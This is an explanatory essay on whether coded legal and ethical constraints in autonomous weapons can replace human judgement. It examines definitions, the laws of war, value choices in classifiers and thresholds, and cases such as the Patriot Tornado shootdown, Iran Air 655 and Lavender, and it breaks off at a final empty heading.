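# Can formal ethical and legal constraints in military autonomous systems replace human judgement?

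## What would it mean for coded rules to replace human judgement in war?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Landmines and the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship fit this description, so such weapons predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. Newer systems can search wider areas and recognise more kinds of target, and some engineers want to keep them within the laws of war by writing those laws into their software. A coded constraint is a legal or ethical limit in a form that software can test and enforce. The best-known design is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded constraints before the weapon carries it out. Lawyers, philosophers, soldiers and engineers disagree about whether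 such constraints could replace a person's judgement, partly because the word "replace" covers several different claims.

### Four men beside a house

Suppose a drone carrying one small missile finds four men with rifles standing against the wall of a two-storey house at the edge of a town. An officer watching the video would probably first ask who the men are. The rifles don't prove that they are fighters, since village guards carry rifles, and so do householders in districts where most families own one. The officer would look at how the men stand, whether they seem to be waiting for someone or hiding, and whether one of them is trying to surrender. The officer would also consider whether anyone is in the house. Washing on a line suggests a family lives there. An hour of video in which nobody goes in or out is only weak evidence that the house is empty, because people stay indoors when they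 hear a drone. The officer might also ask what killing these four men would achieve this evening, and whether in ten minutes they will be crossing an open field, away from the house.

A program gets the same video as numbers. A simple one might permit the missile only if every item on a list came out true:

- for each man, the image classifier's score for "person with rifle" is at least 0.90;
- the men are inside the area, and the time is within the hours, that the commander authorised;
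- no hospital, school or place of worship on the no-strike list lies within 200 metres;
- the estimated number of civilians inside the blast radius is no higher than the limit for the mission;
- nobody in view has raised both hands or shown a white cloth in the last 30 seconds.

The figures are invented. Some of the items are good substitutes for the officer's own checks. A computer, for example, will check a no-strike list more reliably than a tired person at the end of a shift. Other items replace a hard question with an easier one. The officer wanted to know whether the men are enemy fighters, but the program tests whether they are holding rifles. None of the items covers waiting ten minutes, though a programmer could add one that does.

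### Which weapons are in question

The drone is an autonomous weapon system if the officer sends it to search the district for armed men and strike those it finds, but not if the officer picks out these four men and fires, even if its software could have blocked the shot. The United States defines autonomous weapon systems in roughly this way, and Sari (2026) points out that the "operator" in the American definition has to be a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and assists victims of war, uses a similar definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that these weapons strike when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The person who switches the weapon on therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

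Other governments have defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Britain once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had none, but it has since softened its wording. China's 2018 description covered only weapons that nobody can stop after launch and that kill regardless of target. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions and argued that a ban based on one of the narrow ones would apply only to machines that don't exist. Broad definitions can cover too much. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complain that the American wording includes landmines and, read literally, army dogs.

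According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always under live supervision. A good record in these uses would be evidence about guns that shoot down missiles, but very little evidence about whether coded rules could replace human judgement in a drone over a town.

Government experts in Geneva agreed on a common description in September 2026, but Stanciuc reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) that a conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Before the experts adopted the description, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put two points of interpretation on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers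 intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the system chooses. On that reading, "those four men" and "armed men in this district" are legally different instructions, even if the same four people are killed.

### The rules that apply to the strike

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that limit how force is used in war. Three of its principles apply to the decision about the missile.

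Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. The status of a person or thing can change within hours. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to passenger service. A strike that was lawful while the bus carried soldiers is unlawful once it carries passengers again, even though it looks the same from above. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when that person's status is in doubt.

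Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage depend on circumstances. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons gives the example of a strike on an enemy radar. If the strike is part of a concerted attack on a whole air-defence system, the attacker may count its contribution to that larger attack. If an identical radar is struck on its own, the attacker may count only the advantage of that single strike, so a level of civilian harm that was acceptable in the concerted attack might be excessive.

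Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians, together with the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a woman and two children come out of the house as the officer prepares to fire, the officer must reassess the strike. The ICRC concludes that instructions issued before an attack are never sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues. This conclusion bears directly on coded constraints, which are also written in advance. A program, unlike written orders, can keep checking the scene until the last second, but the ICRC holds that such technical features do not by themselves discharge the duty. That is a legal reading by an organisation that also campaigns for a new treaty, and the ICRC acknowledges in its paper that states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons.

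Soldiers also work under rules of engagement, which are orders from a state or commander on when and how they may use force. These are often stricter than the law. A commander might forbid missile strikes within 100 metres of an inhabited house unless headquarters approves, even where the law would leave the decision to the officer on the spot. The reason may be political, such as an ally's objections.

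### A law, an order and a program

A law, an order and a program work differently, so a coded constraint is not just the law in another notation. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), states that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Someone has to apply the law's central words, including "excessive" and "feasible".

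An order passes from one person to another, so a lieutenant who hears "no missiles near inhabited houses" can ask what distance counts as near. She can infer from the order's purpose that it covers a tent with a family in it. She must also refuse a plainly criminal order.

A processor executes a coded rule, so no person receives it and decides how it applies. "Near" becomes a fixed distance, such as 100 metres, and the system treats a tent as a house only if someone included tents in that category. If a drone kills a farmer, it has not broken the law, but the person who activated it may have.

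An order can therefore be lawful and the program still wrong. Suppose the software measures its 100 metres from the outer wall on a map, and the map doesn't show the extension the family built last year. The program runs exactly as its author specified, but the missile lands 95 metres from people asleep, and the commander's order has failed without anyone disobeying it. The experts' draft deals with the two steps separately: under it, instructions to personnel should be consistent with the law, and states should test the systems, including in realistic simulations, so that the people in charge understand what the systems can and cannot do.

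### What the officer has that the list may lack

Judgement here means the skill of seeing which features of a situation matter, applying a rule to them, and noticing when not to follow the rule.

The officer saw that washing on a line mattered, though nobody had told her to look for it. Recognising that such a detail is relevant is the first thing a list of tests can't do by itself. A designer must have thought of the detail, or the training data must have happened to contain it.

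Applying a rule can be hard even when all the features are in view. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he remains protected, but if he is stealing them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and becomes a lawful target for as long as that lasts. A camera may record the same movements in both cases. Surrender is similarly difficult because there is no single agreed way to do it. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk. The ICRC concludes from cases like these that the legal categories cannot be turned entirely into numbers. The cases make it plausible that any fixed list of gestures will miss some, but they don't show how often an officer with the same grainy video would get it right. The ICRC grants that such decisions are already complex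 for people.

Noticing that a rule should not be followed is a separate task. Suppose the four men really are enemy fighters, the house is empty, the rules of engagement allow the strike, and a ceasefire begins in twenty minutes. Every condition on the list is met, but the officer might still let the men go home, and many people would think better of her for it. Such an act is a departure from a rule, meaning that the situation makes it right even though a rule, order or program forbids it or does not call for it.

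Official texts also use "human judgement" in a second sense, to refer to a role that a person must fill. When the experts' draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", this partly means that a human being must do the assessing, however skilled or unskilled that person is. The skill could in principle exist without a person in that role.

### Three claims inside "replace"

Switzerland has defined autonomous weapons as systems that carry out tasks governed by the law of armed conflict "in partial or full replacement of a human". The phrase could mean any of three things.

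Replacing human judgement could mean that code matches human results in ordinary cases, the ones its designers had in mind. This is the easiest claim to test, because officers and the program can judge the same hundred videos and have their answers compared. But the rate of agreement doesn't show how the program's decisions differ from the officers'. Two programs could each disagree with the officers on two videos, one by holding fire when they would have fired and the other by firing when they would not.

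Replacing judgement could also mean that code handles cases its designers did not foresee. Ordinary test cases are poor evidence of this, because the people who choose them tend to choose what they expected. The evidence has to come from outsiders looking for unforeseen cases, or from use in the field. In 2016, France considered it unrealistic to program every scenario of a military operation in advance. It expected that a fully autonomous weapon would therefore have to teach itself, and concluded that such a weapon would be unpredictable. Making the program hold fire in unfamiliar cases would probably help, but the program would have to detect that a case is unfamiliar, and holding fire is sometimes wrong, for instance when a truck full of explosives is approaching a clinic.

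The remaining claim is that code can take over the authority and responsibility for the decision. Among people, skill does not confer either. A new lieutenant may have the authority to order the strike, while the veteran analyst beside her, who reads the video far better, does not. In a 2018 post on ethics and autonomous weapons, the ICRC held that human obligations in the use of force cannot, by definition, be transferred to machines. The same year, Israel objected to science-fiction depictions of these weapons and told other governments that humans are always the ones who decide. If that is correct, a flawless program would have no more authority than a faulty one. But keeping a human in charge on paper may still not be enough. In the same post, the ICRC also calls for a close connection between what the person activating the weapon intends and what the particular attack does, and that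 connection may be missing when a commander switches on a drone for a week.

If a program gets ordinary cases wrong, nobody has a reason to trust it with unusual ones, let alone put it in charge. Getting ordinary cases right is weaker evidence for those further claims. Suppose a trial found that the drone's software agreed with experienced officers on 98 out of 100 videos. That would be impressive evidence about ordinary cases, but it would not show what the software would do with a video of four men with rifles on their backs digging their neighbours out of a collapsed house, or who would be responsible if the missile is fired.

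## How do engineers' values enter military software before anyone adds an ethical rule?

The drone over the town could not count a man as armed until the image classifier's score for "person with rifle" reached 0.90. Someone chose that threshold, and someone had earlier decided that the software should look for rifles. Both were value choices, meaning design decisions that determine whose interests count or how heavily different errors count, whether or not the designer sees them that way. Many design decisions are not value choices. Choosing the faster of two image libraries that give identical results, for example, shifts no risk onto anyone. But many ordinary engineering decisions do shift mistakes from one group of people to another, and in the drone's case they come before any rule about hospitals or white flags.

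### The request

Suppose an army has lost several patrols to ambushes on the road outside a town and wants a drone to help. Its staff could ask for software that finds armed men, finds people preparing an ambush, or warns patrols about anyone near the road. The first will flag the village guards every night, while a drone that only warns patrols may never need a missile. An engineer can't determine by measurement which of these the army ought to want.

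The wording of a system's goal comes very early. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divide a typical purchase into six phases. The army assesses its needs and specifies technical requirements before it looks for suppliers, chooses one, manages the contract and reviews the result. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* that organisations make the most important decisions before engineers start coding: the system's objectives, the risk they will accept, the division of work between people and machine, and the intended uses. They say the army should first ask whether to use such a system at all. Their essay draws on general engineering practice and does not study particular weapons programmes.

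*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) divides the people who take part in these decisions into three groups, which can overlap. Developers, typically data scientists and software engineers, create the software. Integrators, who include project managers, lawyers and specialists in how people work with machines, fit it into an existing organisation and its equipment. Users rely on it. The article concerns software that advises governments on whether to go to war, where the users are ministers and generals. For the drone, the users are the officer and her commanders, but the same division of labour applies fairly well.

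Müller and colleagues describe a best practice in which all three groups write the specification together. If the groups work separately, the developers may never learn that householders in this district carry rifles.

### Classes and labels

The developers now turn the goal into classes, the categories the software uses to sort what the camera picks up. Suppose they choose "person with rifle", "person without rifle" and "vehicle". A common type of classifier divides a total score of 1 among its classes, so it puts every object in one of them. It has to label a man carrying a long spade as a person with a rifle or a person without one. By leaving out an "unsure" class, the developers have decided that the software will always guess.

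The engineers have also left out a class for "surrendering". A fighter who holds his rifle above his head with both hands may get an unusually high score for "person with rifle", because the camera has a clear view of the weapon. If someone later adds a rule against attacking people who surrender, the software can't apply it until somebody builds a separate detector for surrender. The omission has practical reasons, since real footage of people surrendering to drones is scarce and actors may not surrender as frightened people do. A class for "unsure" also has drawbacks, because it sends more cases to a busy officer and gives the enemy a reason to look ambiguous.

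Some people object to any class of human targets. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, proposed that states prohibit systems that target people. Under that proposal, "person with rifle" could not be on the drone's list of permitted targets. A developer who puts it there has taken a side in a political dispute, perhaps without knowing that the dispute exists.

The developers next need pictures to train the software. They might have 40,000 frames from an earlier campaign in open desert, where the fighters wore uniforms and few civilians carried guns. Software trained on these will probably do worse in the town, and its extra mistakes will fall mainly on townspeople. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using "bias" for systemically skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour. Bruun and Bo (2025), in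 *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, warn that such bias can affect compliance with distinction, proportionality and especially precautions. More data would help, but Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to collect data on every aspect of a military environment. If so, the developers must decide which gaps to accept.

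People then have to label the frames, and some frames will show a blurred long object that could be a rifle or a hoe. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, described a close parallel from toxicology in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Other pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the American environmental regulator and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the counts differed each time. In 1990, seven experts using a new classification scheme still could not agree, so they voted and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus.

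Douglas points out that a pathologist has to decide what to do with borderline slides. Calling them all harmless could make dioxin look safer than it is and endanger the public, while calling them all cancerous could burden industry with needless regulation. She accepts that hiding which rats received which dose can help if the borderline slides are spread evenly between the groups. In this study they were not, and signs of liver poisoning revealed which rats had received the higher doses.

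Labelling the drone's frames also involves value judgements. An instruction such as "when in doubt, label it a rifle" is cautious if the software only warns patrols, but reckless if it fires missiles. If four out of seven labellers see a rifle and the frame goes into the training set simply as "rifle", the classifier learns to be confident about a picture that the labellers disagreed on. The developers could keep the split as a label of 4/7, but an army is unlikely to ask whether they did.

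### How much evidence is enough

The philosophical argument behind Douglas's example appeared earlier in Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner started from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example of two factory tests, we would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including the choice of method and the classification of data.

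Engineers don't keep their values out of a drone's software by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to the army. Douglas argues that scientists take risks at earlier stages that the people making the final decision never hear about. The drone's score of 0.93 already reflects the labellers' habit with blurred objects, and a commander can't correct for a habit she doesn't know about. Rudner gave a weaker argument, that to report a probability of p is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p. This is open to doubt, since a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not obviously accepted a second hypothesis about the 70%.

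A weapon that estimates probabilities must still either fire or hold fire, so someone has to set a threshold, the level of certainty the system must reach before it treats a person or object as a target. The usual method is to compare expected losses. Let q be the probability that the target is lawful, L_w the loss from a wrongful attack and L_h the loss from wrongly holding fire, with zero loss for correct decisions.

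- Attacking is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected loss is (1 − q) × L_w.
- Holding fire is a mistake with probability q, so its expected loss is q × L_h.

Attacking has the lower expected loss only if (1 − q) × L_w < q × L_h. Adding q × L_w to both sides gives L_w < q × (L_w + L_h), and therefore:

**attack only if q > L_w / (L_w + L_h)**

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the threshold for attacking is 0.90. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Any threshold therefore implies a ratio. An engineer who chose 0.90 because it sounded strict has in effect adopted nine to one, and has accepted that among targets scoring exactly 0.90, one strike in ten may hit someone who was not a lawful target. A threshold of 0.50, a common default in classification software, implies that killing a farmer is no worse than letting a fighter go.

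This rule also appears outside military software. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) contains the same formula for approving a production process that might fail. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes an example with a threshold of one quarter, which is right when missing something is three times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers who move to weapons work from medical screening or fault detection may be used to such low thresholds.

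If holding fire seems harmful enough, the formula will permit an attack on almost anyone. Suppose L_h is four times L_w, perhaps because the suspect may be about to blow up a barracks. The threshold drops to 0.20, and the formula permits killing people who are probably civilians. The legal scholar Adil Haque would rule this out. As Schmitt and Schauss (2019) report in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Haque requires at least a reasonable belief, meaning that the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected. Only above that minimum does the required certainty vary with the harm an error would cause. A programmer who agrees with Haque has to add the minimum to the formula separately.

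### What the law leaves open

The law does not give a number for the threshold. Schmitt and Schauss found that the diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s considered sharper wording for its rule on doubtful cases, but left the degree of doubt unsettled. States have since used different phrases. Under Britain's military manual, people get the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", and this does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Britain therefore allows the safety of its own soldiers to count towards L_h in the formula. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq used a standard of "reasonable certainty". In 2013 the White House adopted "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

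Some of these standards are matters of policy. *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, published by Just Security, argues that the law of armed conflict does not forbid striking a group of enemy fighters who are all lawful targets merely because one particular leader may not be among them. A government that insists on knowing he is there has made a policy choice. Not every doubt prevents an attack, which is why Schmitt welcomed the Pentagon's revision of its law of war manual in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*.

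Most scholars who have tried to be more exact vary the standard with the case. Haque thinks reasonable belief might be enough to target an insurgent leader if there is no time to learn more, while targeting a member of an armed group who does only minor office work might require near-certainty. Geoffrey Corn, whom Schmitt and Schauss also discuss, borrows a graded set of standards from American search law. Targeting enemy soldiers and military equipment requires only reasonable suspicion, and targeting civilians who take a direct part in hostilities requires a preponderance of the evidence. Lawyers usually take "preponderance" to mean more likely than not, which in the formula means weighing the two errors equally. Many engineers would probably be surprised that a lawyer had proposed such a low standard.

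Schmitt and Schauss reject a single fixed threshold. They use formulas to show how the considerations relate, but warn against turning targeting into a mechanical calculation. If they are right, a threshold set at the factory for every mission reflects the law poorly. The software could recalculate the threshold for each target, but someone would still have to supply values for L_w and L_h.

### What 90 per cent means among civilians

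So far q has been the probability that a target is lawful, but the classifier's score only measures how closely a shape resembles the training pictures labelled "person with rifle". That score may also be poorly calibrated. A score is calibrated if, among all the objects given 0.90, about 90% really are people with rifles. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) tested cost-based thresholds on electricity grids and found that they reduced risk when the probabilities were calibrated. With uncalibrated scores the risk was high, particularly when one type of error cost far more than the other. Power cuts are very different from missile strikes, but a weapons designer should also expect one type of error to be much worse than the other.

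Much also depends on how many combatants there are. In an invented example, 50 of the 1,000 people in view of the drone are combatants. The software has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of combatants, and 90% specificity, so it clears 90% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Others | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged people are combatants, so if the flag is the only evidence, q is about 0.32, far below the 0.90 that a nine-to-one ratio requires. On a front line where 500 of the 1,000 people are combatants, the same software would correctly flag 450 people and wrongly flag 50, raising q to 0.90. To reach 0.90 in the town without missing more combatants, it could wrongly flag at most five of the 950 non-combatants, a specificity of about 99.5%.

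The same figures show why the choice of error measure matters. Developers train a classifier by adjusting it to make some measure of error as small as possible. If they measure the share of people sorted correctly, the software above gets 900 out of 1,000, but a program that never flagged anybody would get 950. If they measure the share of combatants found, a program that flagged everybody would be perfect. Developers therefore have to weigh the errors against each other. According to *Misaligned by Design* (2025), they can train one model and then move its cut-off to suit different weightings, or they can build the weighting into the training and retrain the model whenever the weighting changes.

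The movable cut-off appeals to an army because it keeps the ratio visible and lets the army set it. But a commander under pressure can also lower the cut-off. A ratio built into the training is harder to tamper with, but the officer using the drone may be unable to find out what it is.

### Defaults, screens and tests

One condition on the drone's checklist was that the estimated number of civilians in the blast radius not exceed a limit. If the component that detects civilians crashes, the program gets an empty list, which adds up to zero civilians, so the condition is met. Unless a programmer has made the program distinguish "detector off" from "nobody there", a broken detector will make a strike easier to permit, and the programmer may never have thought of this as a decision about civilians.

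Holding fire when data are missing is the natural default for a drone used to hunt armed men. On a gun that protects a ship from missiles, the same default could kill the crew. The right default depends on how much harm holding fire could do, and a software team that reuses code from the ship's gun in another weapon will also carry over the default chosen for the ship.

Integrators mostly design the screen. For the same output, they could put a red box around a man with the words "HOSTILE 93%", or they could write "object resembling a rifle; about one in three people flagged here is a combatant". The red box is quicker to read, and users often prefer that. Müller and colleagues recall an American experiment with military planning software, published in 2003, in which users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer options. An officer will probably see the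 caveats as clutter until she needs them, so an integrator who removes them is meeting a real demand. In a notice for a meeting in Geneva, SIPRI (2026) identifies procurement as the phase when states specify these requirements for human-machine interaction and carry out legal reviews.

Finally, the system has to pass a test, and someone decides what counts as a pass. If the test scenes contain equal numbers of fighters and civilians, the software with 90% sensitivity and specificity will look about as good as it does at the front line. If no scene shows a surrender, the software can pass without being able to recognise one. Getting through 300 scenes without selecting a civilian is encouraging, but a drone that selects a civilian in 1% of scenes would still have about a 5% chance of that result. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 scenes.

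Douglas describes the same difficulty in the rat study, where 50 female rats at each dose were too few to detect an extra cancer in one animal out of a hundred. A two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. Whoever decides that 300 scenes are enough also decides how large an undetected risk to accept on behalf of the people living under the drone. Assaad and Dorsey add that simulations can't fully reproduce a battlefield, and warn that suppliers may optimise for technical performance rather than legal compliance.

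### Who makes each choice, and who can undo it

For the drone, the choices would probably fall to the three groups roughly as follows. Procurement officials count here as part of the users' organisation.

| Choice | Who mostly makes it | What it takes to change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Users, with advice from integrators | New requirements, perhaps a new contract |
| Classes | Developers | New labels and retraining |
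| Data and labels | Developers and the labellers they instruct | More collection or relabelling, then retraining |
| Error measure | Developers | Retraining |
| Threshold | Developers set it first; integrators or users may adjust it | A change of setting, if the software allows one |
| Action when data are missing | Developers, and integrators where two systems meet | New code and new tests |
| Screen | Integrators | A redesign and fresh training for operators |
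| Test | Users and integrators | New trials |

The officer can easily change only the threshold, and perhaps not even that. She has the least influence over the classes and labels behind the strike, although she takes the most direct part in it. Developers who start from a model bought from another company also inherit choices they didn't make.

When something goes wrong, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error", as Müller and colleagues observed in the 2025 version of *Integrators at War*, and overlook the integrators in between. Integrators are well placed to notice that the developers' labels don't suit the users' war, but they may not be able to do anything about it. The later version notes that powerful users can overrule integrators, or dismiss integrators who work for them as outside consultants. That point is about resort-to-force decisions, but a civilian contractor may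 have little more influence over a colonel who wants the drone by spring.

### Have the requirements already settled these questions?

Engineers might object that this overstates their power, because the army writes the requirements and they meet them. If the contract requires 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity in a town where one person in twenty is a combatant, they might say, the remaining work is technical.

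The objection is right about some choices, such as error rates stated in a contract, which the developer has not chosen. But the official who wrote the contract chose them, so someone still weighed the errors before anyone added an ethical rule. Stating the rates in the contract is still an improvement, because an official can answer for a number in a signed document more easily than a programmer can answer for a default that nobody noticed.

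Outsiders cannot easily tell how often contracts are this precise. Goussac and Boulanin urge states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. They argue that without such guidance, both officials and suppliers are unsure what is required. This suggests that many requirements are vaguer than the objection assumes, though some armies may keep precise figures secret.

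Even a precise specification leaves developers with choices that affect who is wrongly flagged. Suppose two suppliers' software meets the same specification and wrongly flags the same number of people. One supplier's mistakes are scattered across the town, while nearly all of the other's fall on farmers who carry long tools home at dusk, because its labellers treated blurred tools as rifles. Nothing in the contract would distinguish the two products unless its author had thought to include a requirement about farmers. A good integrator might add one once someone has discovered the problem, but it is much less plausible that a specification could cover every such case before the developers have collected any data.

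The objection also assumes that requirements come first. But Goussac and Boulanin note that procurement phases often overlap and repeat for software-heavy and AI-enabled systems, so officials may revise a requirement after seeing what the supplier can build. A system's use can also change, as it did with Project Maven, an American military programme that began as a tool for analysing video. Assaad and Dorsey recount that it took on targeting functions as operators experimented with it, and they argue that such a change calls for a new legal review.

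A new use may also call for a new cut-off. Suppose the drone's software began as an aid for analysts, and the engineers were asked for a cut-off of 0.25 and met that requirement. It was sensible, because an analyst loses only a few seconds on a false alarm but may never get a second look at an ambush. If the army later connects the software to a missile and nobody revisits the cut-off, the software will weigh a wrongful attack as one third as bad as a missed fighter. Dorsey and colleagues recommend recording a system's intended uses and operating assumptions from the planning phase onwards. A note that the 0.25 was meant for analysts would at least give the next engineer a reason to change it.

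## What do accidents and studies show about those values, and can designers choose them openly?

The drone over the town is hypothetical, but real weapons have killed the wrong people after similar choices about categories, displays and tests. The best-documented cases come from air defence, where radars record what happened and governments investigate when an aircraft is shot down.

### The Tornado that resembled a missile

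Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew followed their rules of engagement and fired in self-defence.

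According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), an automatic radio exchange between friendly forces. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry concluded that the criteria contributed to the accident and should have been much tighter, reflecting the known threat from Iraq.

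A broad category protects the battery's crew from unexpected types of missile but puts friendly pilots at risk, and narrowing it shifts some of that risk back to the crew. The engineers who drew up the criteria were therefore making a value choice, much like setting the threshold in the earlier formula, even if they thought they were only compiling a thorough list of missiles.

The criteria were one cause among several. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified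 the aircraft as its path changed. The board also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from other units when its crew fired the missile.

Another Patriot unit later shot down an American F/A-18 jet that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the rate of wrongful shootdowns was roughly one in 20,000 flights. A developer who tested only how often the system shot at friendly aircraft would have been pleased with that rate, but the general in charge of Army air defence considered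 the 18% unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The drone's software had the same difficulty when it moved from the front line to the town. The protocol also had benefits, since none of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged caused any damage. The board cautioned that investigators often had too little data to determine exactly what caused the friendly-fire incidents. The British inquiry's finding about the Tornado is therefore firmer than anything the public summaries establish about the F/A-18.

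Hawley's most serious finding is that a series of operational tests in the years before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the operators' training did not cover it. Hawley traces the operators' mistakes to earlier decisions by concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders. Nobody may ever have decided that the errors were acceptable, but leaving them in place affected the pilots in much the same way as such a decision would have.

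### The airliner that changed its number

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the cruiser's crew believed it was diving towards them at the speed of a fighter jet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the inquiry found that the crew had misinterpreted data from Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system.

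The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes one way this happened. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and the airliner's was first 4474. A nearby American ship, the Sides, was tracking the airliner as 4131. The computer matched the two tracks, kept 4131 for the airliner and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

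A programmer had to decide what should happen to a number no longer in use. Reusing it keeps the list short, but is dangerous if someone on the ship still associates it with the previous aircraft. The designers probably saw this as bookkeeping. They could have left the number unused for ten minutes, or shown a warning when it moved to another aircraft.

The display may also have mattered, although the evidence for this is weaker. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*, written before the Pentagon released its findings, reported that the large screens the captain was probably watching did not show speed or altitude. He would have had to rely on his operators for both. Officials at the time attributed the mistakes to the crew, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Secretary of Defense expected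 changes to the devices that display information on approaching targets. No sailor faced disciplinary action, and the memorandum approving the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) withdrew an administrative censure.

### A reported cut-off in Gaza

The evidence about Lavender, an Israeli military system, is much less secure. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had at one point marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the length of the list depended on where officers set the cut-off score. They also said a manual check of a sample had found about 90% of the results correct. The Israeli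 army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

If both figures are right and the sample was typical, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. Even on this account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon system, because people approved the strikes. The case is still relevant because users could see the reported cut-off and easily change it. In the Patriot case, the criteria were buried in the software, and the danger was that nobody would revisit them.

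### What developers write about

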